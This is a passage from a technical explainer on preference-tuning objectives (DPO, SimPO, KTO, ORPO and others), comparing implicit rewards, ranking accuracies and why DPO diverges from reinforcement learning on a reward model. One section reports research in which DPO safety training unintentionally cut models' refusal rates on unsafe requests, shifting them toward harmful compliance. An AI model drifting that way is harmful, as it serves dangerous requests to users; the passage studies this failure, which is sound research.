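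An average also rewards predictable text. Adding 50 tokens of stock phrases to the chosen response, each with a log probability of −0.2, raises its average from −1.2 to −0.87, above the rejected response's −1.0. If the reference model finds the stock phrases equally predictable, the log-ratio stays at 5. Meng and colleagues saw no sign that SimPO policies exploited this in practice. Their Llama 3 model trained with SimPO gave answers about as long as those from the DPO version. The correlation between a response's length and its average log probability was 0.34 under SimPO, 0.59 under DPO and 0.82 under SimPO without length normalization, which produced long, repetitive text.

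### Which scores solve a regularized reward problem

DPO's implicit reward is the reward for which the policy is optimal under a KL penalty. The table below gives the corresponding scores for the other objectives.

| Objective | Score for a response | Chosen | Rejected | Matching regularized problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-ratio | 0.5 | 0.2 | Reward with a KL penalty |
| IPO | τ × log-ratio | 0.5 | 0.2 | Win rate with a KL penalty |
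| KTO | log-ratio − z₀ | 2 | −1 | Reward with a KL penalty, but the loss does not fit a graded reward |
| SLiC, CPO | log probability | −120 | −50 | Reward with an entropy bonus, apart from the SFT term |
| ORPO | log-odds of p | −0.84 | −0.54 | None |
| SimPO | β × average log probability | −2.4 | −2.0 | Reward with an entropy bonus, only for responses of equal length |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists both KTO and DPO as regularized by an implicit KL term. That description applies to the score, as it would to any policy's log-ratio, but not to the loss.

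*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives a score without a reference model by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of size α. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/α), so the reward is α log π(y | x) plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels in Bradley-Terry comparisons, and the remaining term is CPO's score without the SFT term.

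SimPO divides by response length, so the log Z(x) terms no longer cancel when the two responses differ in length. If α becomes α/|y|, the constant becomes (α/|y|) log Z(x), which is twice as large for a 50-token response as for a 100-token one. Çağatan and Akgün say that the length normalization and the margin are practical additions that don't follow from their derivation.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes SimPO as DPO with a constant in place of the reference probability. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes SimPO's score as a length-normalized DPO reward with a uniform reference model. The second description is exact if the reference model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this reference adds 11.5 to the log-ratio for each token in the response. Dividing by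 length leaves the same 11.5 for every response, so it cancels when two responses are compared. A constant probability per whole response would not cancel after the division. Without length normalization, the reference that is uniform over tokens would give the example's responses log-ratios of 1,031 and 526, which mostly reward length.

The KL penalty supplies a convenient formula and can also stabilize training. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning on an explicit reward model to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, replacing the KL penalty with a length-normalized entropy bonus. At 2.8 billion parameters, every version with the bonus over-optimized the reward model and failed to beat the SFT model, even at learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and below. Runs with the KL penalty stayed stable at 10⁻⁶. At one billion parameters, training with the bonus worked at the lower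 rate, but it worked equally well without any bonus. They ran each setting only once. They suspect that SimPO avoids this failure because its fixed dataset and margin limit how far the policy can move.

A policy can be scored with a reward that its training loss did not fit. For example, anyone with the SFT model can compute the log-ratio of a SimPO policy, which is a valid KL-regularized reward. For an ORPO policy trained directly from a pretrained model, the reference would be the pretrained model, so the log-ratio would include the effect of SFT.

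### Measured reward accuracy

Few measurements compare these scores, and most date from 2024. Meng and colleagues trained policies on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and scored held-out pairs from it using each policy's own reward. SimPO's reward accuracy was consistently higher than DPO's, which they take as evidence that SimPO's reward generalizes better. The test pairs came from the same source as the training data, so the result doesn't cover prompt shift or response shift. The comparison also changes both the policy and the score, so either could explain the difference.

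In the SimPO paper's experiments, reward accuracy rose as the margin γ increased, but the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. On this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges the policy's answers to 805 questions against GPT-4 Turbo's answers. A policy can therefore get better at ranking responses from other sources while its own answers get worse, so win rate is a poor substitute for reward accuracy.

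*RewardBench* includes KTO and DPO models that Contextual AI, the company behind KTO, trained from the same Pythia base models. Used as scorers on the benchmark's 358 chat pairs, the 12-billion-parameter KTO model was right on 74.9% and its DPO counterpart on 66.8%, a difference of 29 pairs. With 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 68.4% and 64.0%, a difference of 16 pairs. KTO's advantage may be real, but the DPO models vary just as much among themselves. The 6.9-billion-parameter DPO model scored 74.9%, well above the 12-billion-parameter one. Differences of this size could come from the training run instead of the objective. Çağatan and Akgün could not get DPO to beat SFT on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, and saw large differences between runs.

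Comparisons of generated answers cover more objectives, but their rankings differ. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with each method and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO, 13.1% for KTO, 11.8% for IPO, 10.9% for SLiC and 9.8% for CPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from a different Mistral-based SFT model and found that KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, well ahead of DPO at 40.0% and ORPO at 36.5%. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, a newer method beats both SimPO and KTO. The researchers tuned their baselines, but each group's own method did best in its own tests, which is a reason for some caution about small gaps.

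More recent benchmarks haven't filled the gap. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, scores a DPO-trained Tülu 3 model by its log-ratio and reports 55.4% accuracy on pairs. This result doesn't show how another objective would have done from the same starting model. Researchers have also used several of these objectives to train models on data labelled by a DPO reward, but this tests the labels, not the other methods' scores.

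No one appears to have published reward accuracies for IPO, ORPO, SLiC or CPO alongside DPO's on the same test pairs. The comparison would not take much compute by current standards. Researchers could train copies of one SFT model, each with a different objective, on the same preference data, then score the same unfamiliar pairs with both the method's own score and the log-ratio. For SimPO and ORPO, the difference between the two accuracies would show how much accuracy depends on the reference model.

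## Ranking responses by probability and by implicit reward

A DPO policy can rank two responses by implicit reward or by probability, and papers sometimes confuse the two. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly by implicit reward. Probability-ranking accuracy is the share ranked correctly by the policy's probabilities alone, without the reference model.

The two rankings can disagree. In the example pair used earlier to compare objectives, the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, but the rejected response is e⁷⁰ times as probable under the policy.

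Let δ be log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x), and let δ_ref be the same difference under the reference model. The probability order is correct when δ > 0, and the implicit reward is correct when δ > δ_ref. In the example, δ is −70 and δ_ref is −73, so only the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. If δ_ref is 20 and training lowers δ to 10, only the probability order is correct. High accuracy on one measure therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on the other.

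Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the ranking of responses by probability in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They state that their measure is not reward accuracy, but the title could easily be read as a claim about both. Chen, Liu and colleagues, who label new data with implicit rewards, are a different group.

### Accuracy of released models

Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from each of several preference datasets and measured how often more than a dozen open models made the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. Preference-tuned models mostly scored below 60%, except on one synthetic dataset. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation pairs, each of which has votes from several people. Ranking by average log probability per token, which the researchers call length-normalized, raised this to 54%.

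Preference training barely changed these figures. The SFT model Zephyr was trained from scored 41.5%, or 54.5% with length normalization. Tülu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1% after DPO. On test pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 46.5% and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 46.0%. Scores were much higher on the synthetic dataset, but not because of preference training. Zephyr-7B-DPO reached 95% there with length normalization, and the pretrained Mistral-7B reached 93.5%.

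Scores fall below 50% mostly because people tend to choose the longer response, which usually has the lower probability, so ranking by probability often picks the shorter one. The effect is largest on Stanford Human Preferences, a set of Reddit replies ranked by upvotes, where every model scored between 23% and 25% on the test pairs without normalization. With normalization, Zephyr-7B-DPO rose from 23.4% to 42.5%. The log-ratio largely avoids this problem because the reference model also gives the longer response a lower probability.

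Chen and colleagues report both versions but doubt that the normalized one means much in practice, since nobody knows how to sample from length-normalized probabilities. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict what a policy will write. But the unnormalized version, which does describe the sampling distribution, largely measures length.

### The accuracy of a perfectly trained policy

A policy that optimized the RLHF objective perfectly would still misrank some pairs, because the KL penalty holds it near the reference model. Taking the ratio of the best policy's probabilities for two responses cancels the normalizer Z(x) and leaves

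δ* = δ_ref + ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) / β

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward equals log( α / (1 − α) ), where α is the share of people who prefer the chosen response. So

δ* = δ_ref + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) )

The idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs for which δ* is positive. It can be computed from the reference model, β and the votes, without training a policy. If three out of four people prefer the chosen response and β is 0.1, the best policy's δ is 11 higher than the reference model's, so a pair with a δ of −20 under the reference model stays misranked.

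Chen and colleagues computed this on AlpacaFarm for five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because they did not know which β some developers had used. The table compares the median of the five results with the accuracy the models achieved.

| Model | Accuracy | Idealized median | Length-normalized accuracy | Length-normalized idealized median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
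| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |

They call the difference, which runs from 19 to 59 percentage points, the alignment gap. These figures are probably too high, partly because the idealized policy is tested on the same pairs it was fitted to, whereas Zephyr was trained on a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The calculation also treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, setting the share that prefers the rejected response to 0.001, although four voters will often agree by chance.

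The unnormalized idealized figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote raises δ by only 0.69, a factor of two in probability. Zephyr's reference model ranked 41.5% of the pairs correctly, and the lowest idealized accuracy for Zephyr was 90%. For both to hold, the reference model would have to misrank nearly half of all pairs by less than a factor of two, but whole responses usually differ in probability by far more than that.

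Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, directly measured a standard deviation of 46.69 for δ_ref, using Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback. They estimate that the best policy at β = 0.1 would put 45.5% of the pairs in the wrong order, an idealized accuracy of 54.5%. This accuracy estimate is probably too low, because their average shift from reward is only 0.20. That shift implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which 50.5% of people would prefer the chosen response, and this seems too close to indifference for a preference dataset.

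The two papers therefore disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how strongly people prefer the chosen response. If δ_ref were normally distributed around zero with the spread that Yang and colleagues found, then at β = 0.1 the best policy would misrank by probability about 7% of pairs under near-unanimous votes (α = 0.999) and about 41% if every vote split three to one. In both cases, it would rank every pair correctly by implicit reward.

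### Why DPO rarely changes the order

To track the probability order during training, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, three times each. They sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, when validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had switched to the right one. The loss still fell, mainly because the gap in implicit reward widened on pairs that were already in the right order. The probability order improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

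This follows from the loss on one pair, which in the present notation is −log σ( β(δ − δ_ref) ). *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model's part as a constant offset for each example, since training can't change it. If the reference model misranks a pair by c, so that δ_ref = −c, the loss is −log σ( β(δ + c) ), which falls steadily as δ rises. The two responses are equally probable at δ = 0, where the loss is −log σ(βc), so the policy ranks the pair correctly only if the loss is no higher than that.

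| βc, the reference model's error times β | Loss at which the order flips | Share of people who must prefer the chosen response for the best policy to flip the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

With β = 0.1, the reference model in the second row makes the rejected response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one. That is a modest error for whole responses, since ten extra tokens in the chosen response, each with a log probability of −1, would cause it. The example pair has an error of 73, so its loss must fall from its current 0.55 to below 0.0007 before the policy makes the chosen response more probable.

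DPO's update weight also shrinks as training corrects a misranked pair. By the time the order flips, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27 if βc is 1, and to 0.007 if βc is 5. IPO's limit is stricter. With τ = 0.1, its target gap is 5, so a policy with zero IPO loss still misranks every pair that the reference model misranked by more than 5 in log-probability.

The last column of the table suggests that in many of these cases the RLHF objective itself calls for the wrong order, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to fixing the reference model's mistakes. Suppose 90% of people prefer the chosen response, β is 0.1, and the reference model misranks the pair with δ = −50. The best policy raises δ by 22, to −28. Its implicit reward predicts the 90% exactly, but it still gives the rejected response a higher probability. The same thing happened in the three-response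 example, where C ranked first by reward and B ranked first by probability.

So the low probability-ranking accuracy doesn't show that DPO learned a poor implicit reward. The training runs suggest that it learned a good one, at least for the training pairs. The average gap in implicit reward grew throughout training in every group, including pairs that stayed in the wrong probability order, except for pairs that went from the right order to the wrong one. The loss on a pair is below 0.69 exactly when the implicit reward ranks it correctly. But good reward accuracy on training pairs is weak evidence of good accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, and the study did not measure reward accuracy on either.

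Yang and colleagues treat the wrong order as a flaw in DPO's derivation. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the best RLHF policy makes every chosen response more probable than its rejected partner. They concede in their appendix that the algebra works without this condition. Their reason is instead that the DPO loss always falls as δ grows, while the best RLHF policy has a finite and possibly negative δ. But the loss always falls with δ only when the labels are unanimous, and then it does so even if the reference model ranked the pair correctly. When the labels split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the loss is lowest at the best policy's δ, even if that is negative.

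Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They damaged the reference model by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. A variant with a margin that pushes the chosen response above the rejected one scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. With the undamaged reference model, the variant led by only 1.5 points, 26.6% to 25.1%.

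This suggests that a bad reference model hurts DPO, but the margin also strengthens the updates generally, so the gain may not come from correcting the order. The experiments can't have used the margin in the published loss, because it contains one divided by the reference model's probability of the response, which is about 10⁵⁴ when the log probability is −125.

### Scaling the reference term, and win rate

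Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when the reference model has more or less influence. They multiplied its part of the loss by a factor s (their γ, a letter that SimPO uses for its margin):

loss = −log σ( β(δ − s · δ_ref) )

Setting s = 1 gives DPO, and s = 0 gives CPO without its SFT term. This loss fits the score β( log π(y | x) − s · log π_ref(y | x) ), so raising s from 0 to 1 moves continuously from ranking by probability to ranking by implicit reward. The best policy's δ becomes s · δ_ref plus the same shift from preferences as before. For the pair with 90% agreement and an error of 50, δ is −28 at s = 1, about 9 at s = 0.25, and −78 at s = 2. Lowering s below 0.44 corrects the order.

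The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so a smaller s also gives misranked pairs a higher initial loss and update weight. With β = 0.1, a pair misranked by 10 starts with a loss of 1.31 and a weight of 0.73 at s = 0. At s = 2, it starts with a loss of 0.31 and a weight of 0.27, as if training had already corrected the ranking.

They trained Pythia-2.8B with nine values of s from 0 to 2 and compared probability-ranking accuracy with win rate, which GPT-4 judged on 500 responses to training prompts. The two measures moved together when s was 1.25 or higher, which kept the policy near the reference model. At smaller values, where the weights moved further, ranking accuracy could rise while the win rate fell. Similarly, within a single DPO run, both measures improved early on, then ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate declined, even though the test loss was still falling.

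The suggested explanation is that pushing the reward gap too far from the reference model damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The experiment can't confirm this because it covers only one model, one dataset and 500 responses per measurement, but it shows that a model with higher probability-ranking accuracy can write worse answers.

The order in which a policy ranks two particular responses by probability is weak evidence of the quality of its samples. Suppose a prompt has one short, bad answer with a probability of 0.01, and a million long, good answers that share the remaining 0.99 equally. Each good answer has a probability of about one in a million, so the policy ranks the bad answer above every good one, even though it answers well 99% of the time. This weakens the study's argument for preferring its measure to reward accuracy, which correctly notes that developers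 sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend their measure as a test of quality, and they point out that a policy could classify preference pairs very well and still write badly. They study it partly because they believe DPO directly optimizes it, which is only loosely true. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly whenever the DPO loss on that pair is below 0.69. For the policy's probabilities to rank the pair correctly, the loss must fall below a threshold that varies from pair to pair with the reference model's error.

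### Later studies and mixed measures

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole experiment on newer models, measuring both accuracies for the same policies, though some later work covers part of it. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran DPO from an unchanged model and from one first fine-tuned on human responses. Because the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, it measured the difference between them in average log probability per token. From both starting points, DPO increased this difference on held-out pairs and made human-written responses less probable. The average difference can grow even if few pairs change order, so this result doesn't contradict the 2024 finding.

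Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, propose a version of SimPO whose margin adapts to each pair. They define ranking accuracy by the policy's probabilities, citing the 2024 study, but their introduction describes it as the implicit reward model's accuracy. They also say that for most DPO-style methods, the sign of the method's own score matches the probability order. Under SimPO, the two can differ when the responses have different lengths. For example, SimPO scores a 100-token response averaging −0.9 per token above a 50-token response averaging −1.0, but the longer response has the lower total log probability (−90 against −50).

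In their results, a Llama 3 8B model scored 64.7% after DPO and 78.1% after SimPO on UltraFeedback pairs like those used in training. If the DPO figure comes from probabilities, as the definition implies, the comparison favours SimPO, whose loss trains those probabilities directly. Ranking the same pairs by DPO's log-ratio might give DPO a higher score.

*AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures in one comparison. The system, built at ByteDance, plans advertising videos by selecting a creative strategy and then drafting instructions for making the video. For each product, the researchers showed users a group of 12 videos, with a similar number of views for each, and used the plans behind the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates as the chosen and rejected responses. They report that DPO raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 49.7% to 56.5% for strategy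 selection and from 50.6% to 58.3% for drafting.

The "before" figures come from ranking responses by the SFT model's probability, and the "after" figures from ranking them by the DPO policy's log-ratio to that model. Bu and colleagues state both formulas and explain that the SFT model has no implicit reward. Its log-ratio to itself is zero for every response, so it can't be used to rank them. The 7.2-point rise therefore reflects a change in the score as well as the model.

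The conclusion about the implicit reward holds here because the baseline happens to be close to 50%. With 5,000 validation pairs for each step, 56.5% and 58.3% are both well above guessing. The figures don't show that the DPO policy now makes the better plans more probable than the worse ones, since its own probability-ranking accuracy could still be near 50%. On data like the Reddit replies, where ranking by probability scores about 24% because of length, the same comparison would have shown a large gain even if the implicit reward did no better than guessing.

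## Why DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model diverge with finite data

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to optimize the same objective as RLHF. Their derivation holds under four conditions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The dataset contains unlimited comparisons, and they cover every response.
- The policy can represent the best policy under the RLHF objective.
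- Training minimizes the loss completely.

Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly. Violating the Bradley-Terry condition makes both methods wrong but does not, by itself, make them disagree. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, and the dataset has equal numbers of all three comparisons. No set of rewards can produce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward. An explicit reward model and DPO minimize the same loss, so both methods arrive at this fit and leave the policy equal to the reference model. The methods disagree because of missing comparisons, networks with limited capacity and incomplete training.

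### A response that nobody compared

In the earlier example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β = 1. Suppose the dataset compares only A with B, and two thirds of people prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, B's reward then exceeds A's by log 2, or about 0.69. Since the reference model makes A twice as probable as B, a policy fits the labels exactly if it makes A and B equally probable. Many policies do this, including the two in the table.

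| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy near the reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.637 | 0.05 |
| Its implicit rewards | −0.29 | 0.41 | 0 | | |
| Policy that mostly answers C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.637 | 1.37 |
| Its implicit rewards | −1.79 | −1.10 | 2.08 | | |

Both policies reach the lowest possible loss on these labels. The one that mostly answers C predicts that 96% of people would prefer C to B, although nobody has judged C. It would also match the other policy's reward accuracy on held-out comparisons of A and B, so a test set from the same source would not reveal the problem.

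RLHF would first train a reward model on the same comparisons. If the reward model is a table with one entry per response, all starting at zero, training raises B's entry to 0.35, lowers A's to −0.35 and leaves C's at zero. The best policy for this reward under the KL penalty gives A and B a probability of 0.447 each and C 0.105, which is close to the policy near the reference.

DPO can reach the same policy. If the policy is also a table, with one adjustable logit per response, each update raises the logit of A or B, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. Training then ends with probabilities of 0.447 for A, 0.447 for B and 0.105 for C. The DPO loss also allows the policy that mostly answers C, but this training does not reach it. In a language model, all responses share the same weights, so an update on A and B also directly raises or lowers C's probability, and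 the labels do not control which.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce some of the policies that minimize it. In their example, the reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero, and the only label prefers the first response to the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss. RLHF can't produce this policy because its optimal policy rescales each response's reference probability, which leaves the third response at zero.

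The second half of the theorem depends on that zero probability, but language models give nearly every token sequence a nonzero probability. Any policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then also the best policy for its own implicit reward, which fits the labels perfectly. So if the reward model can be any function, RLHF permits the same policies as DPO, and the two differ in practice in which of these policies training reaches.

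Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on a synthetic problem with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. Both the reward model and the DPO policy overrated some responses that the dataset didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probabilities of these responses low.

### The KL penalty on sampled responses

They attribute PPO's result to the KL penalty, which RLHF applies to every response the policy generates. Suppose reinforcement learning had reached the policy that mostly answers C, while the reward table still gave C a reward of zero. Four out of five sampled responses would be C, and each would incur a penalty of log 8, or 2.08, so the next updates would make C less probable. The DPO loss also contains the reference model's probabilities, but only for the two responses in each pair. C is never in a pair,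 so the loss can't penalize the policy for making C more probable.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about coverage based on this difference. They assume that the pairs come from the reference model and that the implicit reward is accurate on average over the reference model's responses. They show that DPO can guarantee a good policy only if no policy makes any response more than some fixed number of times as probable as the reference model does, a condition they call global coverage.

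A numerical example illustrates their proof that DPO fails without it. Suppose the reference model only ever answers A or B, β is 1, and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both. The errors cancel when A and B are compared, but the policy's probabilities for them add up to only 0.905. The remaining 0.095 must go to responses that the reference model never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite. If the reference model instead gave those responses a total probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, they would still add about 9 to the divergence, far more than any reward the policy could plausibly gain from this change.

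RLHF needs a weaker condition, which has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues can use it because they assume that a reward model's scores lie between −R and R. Staying at the reference model incurs no KL penalty, so the optimal policy's penalty cannot exceed the reward it gains over that model. That gain is at most 2R, so the policy's divergence is at most 2R/β. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize reward scores, whereas nothing comparable limits a policy's log-ratio. The resulting limit is loose, though. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100, while Rafailov and colleagues targeted divergences of 3 to 12 in their RLHF runs.

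Song and colleagues then added the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), samples unlabeled responses from the current policy and penalizes their divergence from the reference model. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 and the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These are averages over three runs. A divergence of 49 is still large, and HyPO's win rates remained below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap.

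Incomplete training adds to the problem. Most pairs have a single label, and the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, so the result depends on when the developer stops training. When Song and colleagues trained for five epochs, the DPO policy drifted further from the reference model than the HyPO policy did. Reward model training in RLHF has a similar problem, but the policy training that follows still penalizes drift.

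### Why chosen responses become less probable

DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, as in Lambert's run on a small Olmo model. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's averages below zero over the reference model's own responses. When developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its own output, so their probability should fall on average. If both responses in each pair are sampled from the reference model, this argument shows only that the average over chosen and rejected responses together must fall.

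The probability of chosen responses can also fall when training succeeds. Song and colleagues describe a policy that represents each of three responses by two features, with the middle response halfway between the other two. Their printed reward weights make the response outside the dataset the worst, which contradicts their conclusion, but swapping the weights gives the intended case, with rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. The dataset compares only the first two responses. Starting from equal probabilities with β = 1, the best policy lowers the probability of the chosen response from 0.33 to 0.01 and raises that of the unseen best response to 0.99, because it has correctly extrapolated that more of the second feature is better. In a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model lowered the probability of chosen responses while raising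 that of the best response, which was not in the data.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the probability can also go to responses with the opposite meaning. They call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". To rule out complicated causes, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with two one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. With "Yes" chosen and "No" rejected, the probability of "Yes" also fell, but it went mostly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

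In their explanation, a model scores each token by taking the inner product of the model's internal state with the token's unembedding vector. This score is the token's logit. Raising the logit of "No" and lowering that of "Never" moves the internal state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector measures agreement and the second measures emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). This difference is (0.5, −1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is more negative than "No".

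If training moves the internal state by twice this difference, the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" change by −1, −3.5 and +1. Their probabilities go from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.29, 0.01 and 0.71. The DPO loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.08. The implicit rewards are −0.74 for "No", −3.24 for "Never" and 1.26 for "Yes". They rank "No" above "Never", as in the training pair, but they rank the opposite answer, "Yes", above both.

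For longer responses, the analysis suggests that displacement is worse when the chosen and rejected responses produce similar internal states. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They sum the internal states over each response's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses' probability rose in subsets with low scores and fell further as scores increased. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits between the two responses, did not predict the fall.

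They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. When a pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer, the label always preferred the refusal. A separate reward model chose between responses of the same kind. On more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Total probability moved from refusing to complying, so the implicit reward will tend to favour compliance, although no label preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. The training pairs were the models' own responses, so starting with on-policy data isn't enough to prevent this.

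Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Xu and colleagues found a similar effect on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate safety and helpfulness labels. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe raised the share of safe answers from a DPO-trained Llama 2 7B from 71.8% to 95.8%, although removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model less helpful. Both results suggest that training on pairs whose responses share a fault or a merit can teach a policy behavior that isn't specified by the labels.

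### Policies that cannot express the true reward

More data would not always eliminate the divergence. Gopalan and colleagues proved that DPO chooses, from the implicit rewards its network can represent, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. This measure of closeness weights each comparison by how often it appears in the dataset. If the network can represent the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, collecting different pairs changes the policy, even if every label is accurate.

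In the earlier example with responses D, E and F, mostly comparing D with F led DPO to set the policy's single weight, θ, to 1, which lowered the average reward from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning on the true reward, with β = 1 and the same one-weight policy, would set θ to about −1, giving E, the best response, a probability of 0.67 and raising the average reward to 2.42. RLHF cannot lower the average reward if its reward model is right, because it could always keep the reference model, which incurs no penalty. DPO lowered the reward even though the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, which satisfies Song and colleagues' coverage condition. That condition therefore does not guarantee a good policy when the network is too limited.

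This comparison assumes that RLHF has the true reward. With unlimited labels, even the rare comparisons would be enough for a flexible reward model to learn the true reward, but a reward model as limited as the policy would make the same mistake as DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs cases in which the reward model can represent more functions than the policy. In one of them, DPO returns the reference policy unchanged for any β, while RLHF finds a better policy. Gopalan and colleagues object that this case relies on an unusually symmetric reward. Real reward models are usually about the same size as the policy, so RLHF's advantage depends on whether judging an answer is easier than writing one.

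AuxDPO, a remedy proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response to account for the part of the labels that the policy cannot express. A penalty keeps these numbers from accounting for anything that the policy's own weights could learn. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. DPO raised the share of correct answers from 25.4% to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. This suggests that the correction helps on questions far from the training data, though a better score on generated answers doesn't show that the policy's implicit reward ranks responses more accurately.

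*Explicit Preference Optimization* proves a different limitation, which applies to a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, any loss in this family that improves the model on the poor prompts will make it worse on the ideal ones. Moving the log-ratios away from zero almost always reduces the DPO loss, even when the reference model needs no improvement.

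For example, suppose 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model already gives it a probability of 0.8. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of 4 to 1 by another 4, giving 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. This makes the model worse if its answers should match the distribution of people's preferences. But RLHF with the true reward gives exactly the same policy, because the KL penalty still lets the policy change whenever the rewards differ. So the theorem is better read as a criticism of the objective that the two methods share than as an explanation of why they diverge. The paper's own losses, which don't define an implicit reward, are designed to leave an ideal reference model unchanged.

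### How many comparisons the guarantees require

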